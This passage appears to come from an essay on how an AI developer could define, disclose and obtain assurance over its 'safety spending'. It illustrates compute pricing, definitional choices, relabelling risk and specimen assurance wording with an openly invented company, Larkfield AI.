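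Suppose Anthropic used 1,000 chip-hours for AI research. On EconoTimes' reading, AI-driven research used 120 of them, and an unknown share of the 120 went to safety. On IT之家's reading, 12% of the AI-driven research was safety work, but the total amount of AI-driven research is unknown. One of the two is presumably mistaken. A developer could prevent such mistakes by printing the numerator and denominator beside each percentage.

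A plainer name would also help. "Computing used by our dedicated safety research teams" is clumsy, but it is much harder to mistake for a measure of how safe the models are. As with Shell's renewables division, an accurate total under the wrong name can mislead people who don't read the basis of preparation.

Readers may also want examples of what the developer counted. Dean and Larsen propose that each disclosure describe perhaps 30 projects drawn at random from the non-capability category, with larger projects more likely to be selected. Outside experts could then judge the definition by the projects counted under it. A developer may object that the descriptions would help its competitors.

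Outside assessors have already encountered this objection. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the research organisation METR had extensive access to Anthropic to study how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the published assessment. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could speed up other developers.

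Helping competitors move faster could itself make AI more dangerous, so this may be a good reason to redact. But if a developer redacted most of its sampled projects, readers could no longer judge the definition themselves. METR could at least disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. A safety spending report would need a similar rule.

### Can any definition be suitable?

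Supporters of a company-written definition can point out that accountants already sort costs by purpose. American accounting rules describe research as a search "aimed at" discovering new knowledge that might lead to a product or process, and auditors check companies' research and development expenses every year without having to know anyone's private intentions. The suitability test also doesn't require a perfect boundary, as the IAASB's market share example shows.

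On this view, a developer can leave mixed work out, as Anthropic did, or show it on a separate line. The first line then gives a minimum that few people would dispute, and readers can add as much of the second as they think reasonable. Outsiders would learn far more from such a disclosure than they did from OpenAI's pledge.

Critics reasonably object that safety research is harder to separate from a company's other work than ordinary research is. Ordinary research is usually easy to tell apart from manufacturing or advertising, which involve different people doing different things. But safety research and capability research can involve the same people using the same methods on the same chips, so an auditor may be unable to separate two experiments that differ mainly in why someone wanted the result.

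The critics' other argument concerns relevance. Some of the most valuable safety work may change how a developer trains its main model, and such work is also the most likely to improve the product. A definition that excludes it will miss much of what matters and make a developer look worse for building safety into its products instead of giving it to a separate team. But including it will let in a great deal of ordinary product development. This overlap matters in Gan's model, where committing early to a fixed safety share costs little unless safety work also advances capability.

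The critics are right about a single total called "safety spending", because no definition could make it reliable without excluding much of what readers take it to include. They are less persuasive about a narrower figure with an accurate name, such as the cost of a named group of safety teams. Two practitioners with a staff list and a log of computing jobs should usually agree on that cost. A regulator could use it to test a pledge about those teams, and a practitioner could properly accept its definition, provided the developer also disclosed when people or projects moved between teams.

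### What better drafting can and cannot fix

The current draft should fail, but many of its faults are ordinary ones that a careful author could correct before a practitioner accepted the work.

| Fault in the draft | Rule that would correct it |
|---|---|
| Unclear which teams and companies count | List them, and disclose any reorganisation |
| No rule for mixed work | Exclude it, or report it on its own line |
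| Cost depends on which chip contract applies | Charge every team the same average price |
| Developer could choose a favourable week | Report the full year |
| No total to compare the figure with | Publish all research spending on the same basis |
| Name suggests that the models are safe | Name the figure after what it counts |

Other faults would remain however the definition was redrafted. Spending does not measure whether the research worked. The developer will still choose among several defensible definitions. And as long as the definition depends on purpose, the practitioner will have to rely on evidence of what people intended.

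Other accounting rules test a company's stated intentions against what it does next. An American company can generally carry a bond at cost, adjusted over time, rather than at market price if it intends and is able to hold the bond to maturity. If it sells such bonds early without a permitted reason, it can lose the right to treat its other bonds this way, because the sale is good evidence that it did not mean what it said.

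Safety research has no such clear test. Suppose a team that wants to catch deception develops a method for finding errors in a model's reasoning. Six months later, colleagues use the method in training, and the next model is better at mathematics. This doesn't show that the team's real purpose was commercial. The developer might even be criticised for not using a good safety method.

At best, a developer can define safety spending by a record of the work's purpose, such as a proposal that someone with budget authority approved before the work began. A practitioner can check that the proposal exists, that its date is genuine and that the team did roughly what it described. But staff will soon learn how to word proposals so that they qualify. If proposals marked "safety" get chips sooner, researchers will find a safety reason for work they wanted to do anyway, and in many cases the reason will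 be true.

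## A worked basis of preparation for AI safety spending

Larkfield AI is an invented developer with invented figures. In 2027 it has $10 billion of audited research and development expense, and it wants to publish how much of this went on safety. The scale is realistic for a leading developer. Anthropic recorded $8.945 billion of compute and infrastructure expense in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026).

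Larkfield's accountants sort the $10,000 million into six categories. The first combines alignment research, which tries to make models do what people intend, with interpretability research, which studies how models reach their answers. Dangerous-capability testing checks whether a model could, for example, help someone attack a computer network. Misuse safeguards are the filters and other tools that stop people from using models in such harmful ways. Post-training is the later stage of training, which shapes how a model responds to people, and it makes Larkfield's models both safer and more useful. The fifth category is security, which protects the models from theft, and the sixth is everything else.

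### Three correct answers

Larkfield could reasonably draw the line around safety in at least three places.

| Activity ($ million) | All spending | Narrow definition | Middle definition | Broad definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment and interpretability research | 300 | 300 | 300 | 300 |
| Dangerous-capability testing | 150 | 150 | 150 | 150 |
| Misuse safeguards | 250 | | 250 | 250 |
| Post-training for both safety and usefulness | 1,200 | | | 1,200 |
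| Security | 400 | | | 400 |
| Everything else | 7,700 | | | |
| Total | 10,000 | 450 | 700 | 2,300 |
| Share of research and development | 100% | 4.5% | 7% | 23% |

A practitioner could recalculate each total and find no error. Larkfield chooses the middle definition and reports $700 million.

Suppose the practitioner treats an error of 5% as material, the threshold EY generally used for Google Play. On Larkfield's reported $700 million, that is $35 million. The practitioner then finds a $50 million project under misuse safeguards whose team was building a faster coding assistant. The correct figure is $650 million, so the reported figure is materially misstated, and Larkfield must correct it to get a clean conclusion.

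Moving from the narrowest definition to the broadest adds $1,850 million to the total, 37 times the amount for the coding assistant. This difference is not a misstatement, because each total matches its own definition. The practitioner can reject a definition as unsuitable or misleading, but the 5% threshold protects readers only from mistakes in applying a definition.

The threshold may also need to be lower than 5%. If Larkfield had promised to spend at least 7% on safety, an error of $10 million would matter, because $690 million is only 6.9%.

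### Dividing up post-training

The middle definition excludes all $1,200 million of post-training spending, although some of that work makes the models safer. If Larkfield counted 25% of this spending, safety spending would rise by $300 million to $1,000 million, or 10% of research and development expense. Each additional 10% of post-training spending counted would add $120 million and raise that share by 1.2 percentage points.

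| Share of post-training counted | Safety spending | Share of research and development |
|---|---|---|
| None | $700 million | 7.0% |
| 10% | $820 million | 8.2% |
| 25% | $1,000 million | 10.0% |
| 40% | $1,180 million | 11.8% |
| 50% | $1,300 million | 13.0% |
| All | $1,900 million | 19.0% |

It is hard to say which row is right. Suppose a quarter of the examples Larkfield uses in post-training teach a model to refuse dangerous requests or admit its mistakes, and the rest teach it to write code and do other useful work. Coding tasks run for much longer, so the safety examples might use only 10% of the computing power. But people might need to write them carefully, taking 40% of the staff time. Larkfield could defend measuring by examples, computing power or staff time, and its safety share would be 10%, 8.2% or 11.8% respectively.

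The wording of the rule also affects what a practitioner can check. If Larkfield writes "we count 25% of post-training", the practitioner can confirm the amount to the dollar. But the 25% is a convention, and Larkfield could stop all its safety training without changing the percentage. If the rule is "we count the share of staff time spent on safety", the result reflects actual safety work better but is much harder to verify. With safety spending at $1,000 million, a 5% error is $50 million, or about four percentage points of post-training. Researchers who estimate at the end of each month how they divided their time are unlikely to be that accurate.

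Larkfield therefore keeps post-training out of its headline figure and gives readers the means to add it back:

> Safety spending excludes the $1,200 million we spent on post-training that serves both safety and usefulness. Counting 25% of that amount would bring safety spending to $1,000 million, or 10% of research and development expense. Each further 10 percentage points counted would add $120 million, or 1.2% of research and development expense. The 25% is an illustration, not a measurement.

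This avoids hiding a single disputed judgement inside the total. The practitioner still has to check project records and computing logs to confirm that the $1,200 million was spent on post-training, but nobody has to decide how much of it was "for" safety. But Larkfield will look less committed to safety than a competitor that counts all its post-training as safety spending, at least to people who read only the headline.

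### The activity table and the audited total

Larkfield publishes the first two columns of its activity table, so readers who disagree with the company's total can calculate their own. For example, a reader who counts security as part of safety can add $400 million and get $1,100 million, or 11%.

To support the table, Larkfield needs to give every project a code when a manager approves its budget. A practitioner would probably read the proposal and some of the results for every safety project above $35 million, since any one of them alone could cause a material error. They would sample the smaller safety projects, as well as projects from the other lines to look for safety work that Larkfield had missed.

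People who work on several projects need time records. These are easy to fill in carelessly, so the practitioner would compare them with other evidence, such as who wrote the code and who attended project meetings. A rough calculation can also help check the reported staff cost. If 600 people work on the three safety activities at an average of $600,000 a year each, staff should cost about $360 million, and a reported $500 million would need an explanation. The AUASB requires practitioners who rely on this kind of comparison to work out their own expectation and judge the result against it.

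The next disclosure is a reconciliation to the audited accounts. Larkfield's safety teams have their own budget reports, which total $690 million and follow different rules from the accounts.

| | $ million |
|---|---|
| Safety teams' budget reports | 690 |
| Less: cost of running misuse filters on customers' requests, which the accounts treat as a cost of serving customers | (110) |
| Add: share awards to safety staff, which the budgets leave out | 120 |
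| Safety spending within audited research and development expense | 700 |

Without this schedule, Larkfield could divide a safety figure prepared on one basis by a research total prepared on another. Companies can report costs with or without share awards, for example. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that Anthropic is profitable on an adjusted basis that leaves out stock-based pay and charitable charges. If Larkfield left share awards out of safety spending but kept them in the research total, safety spending would fall from 7% to 5.8% of that total. Including them in both figures is consistent, but then a rise in the share price can increase safety spending even if Larkfield hires nobody.

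The practitioner would trace the adjustments to payroll and the ledgers, and agree the $10,000 million to the audited accounts. They may be able to use some of the financial auditor's work, but that auditor had no reason to test how Larkfield divided the total, because moving $50 million from one project to another doesn't change the total.

A real developer might first have to separate the cost of research chips from the cost of chips that serve customers, if its accounts put both on the same expense line.

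### What Larkfield leaves out

Some readers will assume that "safety spending" includes anything a developer does to prevent harm. The exclusions correct that impression:

> Safety spending excludes the cost of running filters on customers' requests ($110 million), routine monitoring of our own AI agents and training runs ($600 million), and all charitable donations ($80 million). It also excludes computing power we have ordered but not yet used.

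Monitoring is the hardest of these to leave out. OpenAI said its new safety monitoring needs about 20% more computing power, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*. At that rate, monitoring would add $600 million to $3,000 million of computing, the amount listed in Larkfield's exclusions. Counting it would raise safety spending from $700 million to $1,300 million. But monitoring catches ordinary faults as well as dangerous actions, and its cost grows automatically as Larkfield runs more agents. Larkfield publishes the amount so that readers can decide whether to count it.

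Orders for future chips are easier to exclude. Rijo reports that Anthropic's purchase commitments and leases total about $895.4 billion, nearly all for computing power and infrastructure. If a developer earmarked 1% of such a sum for safety, it could announce almost $9 billion of "safety commitments" years before a researcher used any of the chips. Larkfield counts computing only when the cost appears in its audited expenses.

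The practitioner would test the exclusions by looking for excluded items in the $700 million, for instance by searching the computing logs for filters and monitoring software. They would also check the amounts that Larkfield prints beside the exclusions, because readers may use those amounts to calculate their own totals.

### Pricing the computing power

Computing power accounts for $300 million of Larkfield's $700 million. Its researchers used 2,500 million chip-hours in 2027, and the safety teams used 125 million of them, or 5%. Larkfield bought 2,000 million chip-hours under long contracts at $2 each and rented the other 500 million at short notice for $4 each, so the average price was $2.40.

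| Price Larkfield charges its safety teams | Their computing cost | Safety spending | Share of research and development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-contract price, $2.00 | $250 million | $650 million | 6.5% |
| Average price, $2.40 | $300 million | $700 million | 7.0% |
| Short-notice price, $4.00 | $500 million | $900 million | 9.0% |

The safety teams run the same experiments in all three rows, but the choice of price changes the total by up to $250 million, seven times the practitioner's threshold.

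Charging every team the average price gives a total equal to the company's actual bill, and the average is easier to check than the $4 price. The argument for $4 is that Larkfield could have rented fewer chips at short notice if the safety teams had used fewer, so their last chip-hour cost $4. But the same is true of every other team, and charging them all $4 would give a total $4,000 million higher than the actual bill.

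Charging each team for the particular chips it used would be worse. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) describes software that Anthropic uses to spread its work across several kinds of chip at different cloud companies. If Larkfield had a similar system, its safety spending would depend partly on where the software happened to send a job.

Different chips also do different amounts of work in an hour, so Larkfield needs to publish a weight for each type. Suppose the safety teams use old chips for 10 hours while everyone else uses new ones for 90 hours, and a new chip does twice as much work per hour. By raw hours, the safety teams have 10% of the computing. After weighting, they have 10 of 190 weighted hours, or 5.3%. Dean and Larsen include a weighting step in their proposed disclosures for the same reason.

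Larkfield's rule covers both points:

> We charge all research teams the same average price per chip-hour, which includes the cost of idle reserved chips. We weight chip-hours by each chip type's processing speed, using the weights in the annex. Safety teams used 5% of weighted research chip-hours in 2027.

The last sentence lets readers separate changes in price from changes in use. If the average price rose to $3 the following year, the same 125 million chip-hours would cost $375 million. Safety spending would be $75 million higher even with no extra experiments, but the 5% would change only if other teams' use changed.

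Larkfield's reported price per chip-hour could also fall if it switched from renting computing capacity to leasing it, even if it paid the same amount. Under American accounting rules, a company with certain kinds of lease records part of its payments as interest, which would fall outside research and development expense. Forlini reports that Anthropic is starting to lease capacity in data centres that partners set up for it. Larkfield should therefore explain in its basis of preparation how it treats leases.

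The practitioner would check the average price against suppliers' invoices and the total hours against the capacity Larkfield had available. To check the 5%, they would need the computing logs, which don't always show what a job was for. One entry in Dean and Larsen's sample log is a research job of 12,400 chip-hours that runs a script called evals.py. The name shows that the script tests a model, but it could be testing the model's ability to attack a power grid or its ability at mathematics. Larkfield would have to attach a project code to every job, and the practitioner would have to read some of the scripts and results to check that they match the project codes.

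### The denominator and earlier years

Larkfield has to say what its 7% is a percentage of:

> We give safety spending as a share of the total research and development expense in our audited accounts, which was $10,000 million. Safety spending would be 4.4% of all operating expenses, which were $16,000 million.

Larkfield's 7% measures spending and the 6% that Anthropic published measures computing power, so the two figures don't show that Larkfield does more. Larkfield's closest figure is its 5% of chip-hours, which is lower than Anthropic's 6%, and even those two may count different projects.

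A share can also fall when safety work hasn't changed. Nolan reports that Anthropic's operating expenses rose from $10.6 billion to $17.5 billion in a single quarter. A developer with those expenses and a steady $700 million of safety spending would have seen its share drop from 6.6% to 4.0%. Some of that drop would have come from the donation-matching charges, which are unrelated to research. Larkfield therefore publishes the dollar amount next to the percentage. The practitioner can agree the denominator to the accounts, but should also ask whether Larkfield has moved any research to partners whose costs don't appear in them.

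Comparisons with earlier years need more care. In 2026 Larkfield used the narrow definition and reported $400 million out of $8,000 million, or 5%. It didn't count another $200 million that it spent on misuse safeguards that year.

| | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| What Larkfield published each year | 5.0% | 7.0% |
| Narrow definition in both years | 5.0% | 4.5% |
| Middle definition in both years | 7.5% | 7.0% |

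The published share rose by two percentage points, but it fell by half a point when either definition is applied to both years. Restating 2026 at 7.5% makes the two years comparable. To do this, Larkfield must keep its old project codes, time records and computing logs, and the practitioner must test them if the assurance is to cover both years.

Some changes in the share will be real. Anthropic expects its own measurements to shift if developers coordinate to slow down AI development. Readers can recognise such a shift only if the definition has stayed the same or the company has restated the earlier years.

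### A log of changes, and who approved them

A company can also change its safety spending without rewriting the definition, for example by moving a team. Larkfield keeps a dated log of both kinds of change.

| Date in 2027 | Change | Effect on safety spending |
|---|---|---|
| 1 January | Added misuse safeguards to the definition | +$250 million |
| 1 April | Moved a team of 40 from post-training to alignment research | +$30 million |
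| 1 September | Moved tests of ordinary coding skill out of dangerous-capability testing | –$15 million |

The practitioner should ask whether the 40 people reassigned in April are doing different work. If only their manager changed, Larkfield's reported safety spending rose by $30 million with no extra safety research. That is below the practitioner's threshold of $35 million, but two such moves would exceed it, so the log should include much smaller changes, perhaps everything above $5 million. For evidence, the practitioner can compare the lists of project codes at the start and end of the year and read what the reassigned teams produced before and after the move.

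The basis of preparation ends with the approval:

> Our board's safety committee approved version 2.0 of this definition on 10 December 2026. We wrote it mainly for legislators, regulators and investors, and consulted six of them. No committee member's bonus depends on the figure.

Larkfield can't consult everyone who might read the figure. When many people have access to a report, the AUASB accepts that the intended users may be limited to major stakeholders with significant interests in common. Naming those stakeholders helps other readers see that the definition wasn't written to answer their questions.

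The date also matters, because a committee that approves a definition in December 2026 can't know which version will look best for 2027, though it can make a good guess. The practitioner would read the committee's minutes, the comments from the people it consulted and the terms of managers' bonuses. If every outsider had asked Larkfield to leave out misuse safeguards and the committee had ignored them, the practitioner would want to know that before accepting the definition as neutral.

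### Keeping secrets without changing the total

Larkfield has good reasons to keep some of this information private. Competitors could learn from its project descriptions, and attackers could learn from a detailed account of its security. Chip prices are sensitive too. Anthropic's cloud suppliers also compete with it, and Forlini reports Anthropic's warning that they may "gain insight" into how its business runs.

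The rules on confidential omissions are narrow, so Larkfield should keep secret projects in the total and withhold only their descriptions. It can still report $400 million for security without listing what the money bought.

If Larkfield published both the $300 million computing cost and the 125 million chip-hours, anyone could divide one by the other and get the chip price, $2.40 an hour. Publishing the 5% share instead of the hours keeps that price private. A reader can still work out that research computing cost $6,000 million in all.

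If Larkfield withholds project descriptions, readers are less able to judge whether its idea of safety work matches theirs. The practitioner can see the confidential files, but checks projects against the company's definition and may know little about AI. Larkfield could also show the full list to outside researchers and publish their opinion of it. Evaluators with the kind of access that Anthropic plans to offer could do this well, but they would need to be free to publish their disagreement even if they couldn't describe the project that caused it.

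### Will a target lead to relabelling?

The strongest practical objection to this exercise is that companies will start to manage the number. Suppose Larkfield reports 7% and promises 10% for 2028. If its research budget stays the same, it needs another $300 million of safety spending. It can pay for new researchers and experiments, or it can reclassify a quarter of its post-training spending as safety work, which costs nothing and produces the same percentage.

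The disclosures would reveal that move. The post-training line would fall from $1,200 million to $900 million, Larkfield would have to record the change in the log, and a restated 2027 figure would also be 10%. A $300 million move out of "everything else" would be much harder to spot, because it is less than 4% of that line. A practitioner would have to find it by concentrating on projects that changed codes, new projects run by old teams, and proposals rewritten after Larkfield announced the target.

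If managers relabel projects to mislead people, the AUASB treats this as fraud, and practitioners have to take that risk seriously. But a lot of relabelling will be more innocent, as when a manager who knows the company is short of its target counts an ambiguous project as safety spending.

Dean and Larsen are pessimistic about ordinary logs in this situation. They argue that their basic method isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown in AI development, because companies would be under great pressure to get round it. With extra measures, they hope to reach an error of 6%. If that error applied to all of Larkfield's research computing, it would be $360 million, more than the $300 million Larkfield reports for safety computing. Larkfield's own target would create less pressure than a legal limit on its research, but the comparison is a reason not to base a law on a figure like this one.

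To make a target safer, Larkfield could freeze the definition for the length of the promise, judging 2028 by the rules of 2027 even if it later improves its headline measure. Some loan agreements work this way, testing the borrower's ratios under the accounting rules that applied at signing. Larkfield could also count only research that it publishes. The AI Futures Project's proposed minimum, which Gan describes, applies to "transparent" safety research. A company will find it harder to pass off a product feature as safety research if outsiders can read the results. But this rule would leave out valuable work that is too dangerous to publish.

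The objection is a good argument against treating 10% as an achievement in itself, but a weaker one against publishing the figure. A developer that publishes nothing can also relabel its projects, and outsiders will have no table or log in which to spot the change.

### Specimen wording for the assurance report

Larkfield publishes the figure in its sustainability report, so its practitioner uses ISSA 5000. If Larkfield published the same figure on a research page instead, it might not fit the general standard, ISAE 3000 (Revised). The IAASB's *Non-Authoritative Guidance on Applying ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2021) allows a mixture of financial and other information when historical financial information is a relatively minor part, but it makes up most of this figure.

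The practitioner gives limited assurance, which is the more likely choice for a new metric. The AUASB allows separate conclusions on different aspects of a topic, so the practitioner could instead give reasonable assurance on the number of chip-hours and limited assurance on how Larkfield sorted its projects. This could confuse readers.

EY's report on Meta is a useful model for the limits. EY warned that different but acceptable measurement techniques can produce materially different results, and stated plainly which judgements it had not examined. Larkfield's practitioner can be more specific, because the activity table shows how large the difference is. The main paragraphs might read:

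> We carried out a limited assurance engagement on Larkfield AI's safety spending of $700 million, or 7% of research and development expense, for the year ended 31 December 2027. Nothing has come to our attention that causes us to believe that this figure is not prepared, in all material respects, in accordance with Larkfield's Basis of Preparation for Safety Spending, version 2.0, dated 10 December 2026, which appears on pages 40 to 46. We draw attention to the activity table on page 41. Larkfield wrote its own definition of safety spending, and no recognised standard exists. Under other definitions that the table allows, the figure could range from $450 million to $2,300 million. Our conclusion is not modified in respect of this matter. We compared the total with the audited accounts, recalculated the average price of computing power, and read the proposals for all safety projects above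 $35 million and for 60 smaller ones. We tested whether these projects met Larkfield's definition. We did less work than a reasonable assurance engagement would require, so the level of assurance is substantially lower. We give no assurance that Larkfield's definition is the best available, that another developer's figure is comparable, or that 25% is the right share of post-training to count as safety work. We have not assessed whether Larkfield spent enough on safety, or whether the spending made its models safer. Our work did not cover the 2026 figures.
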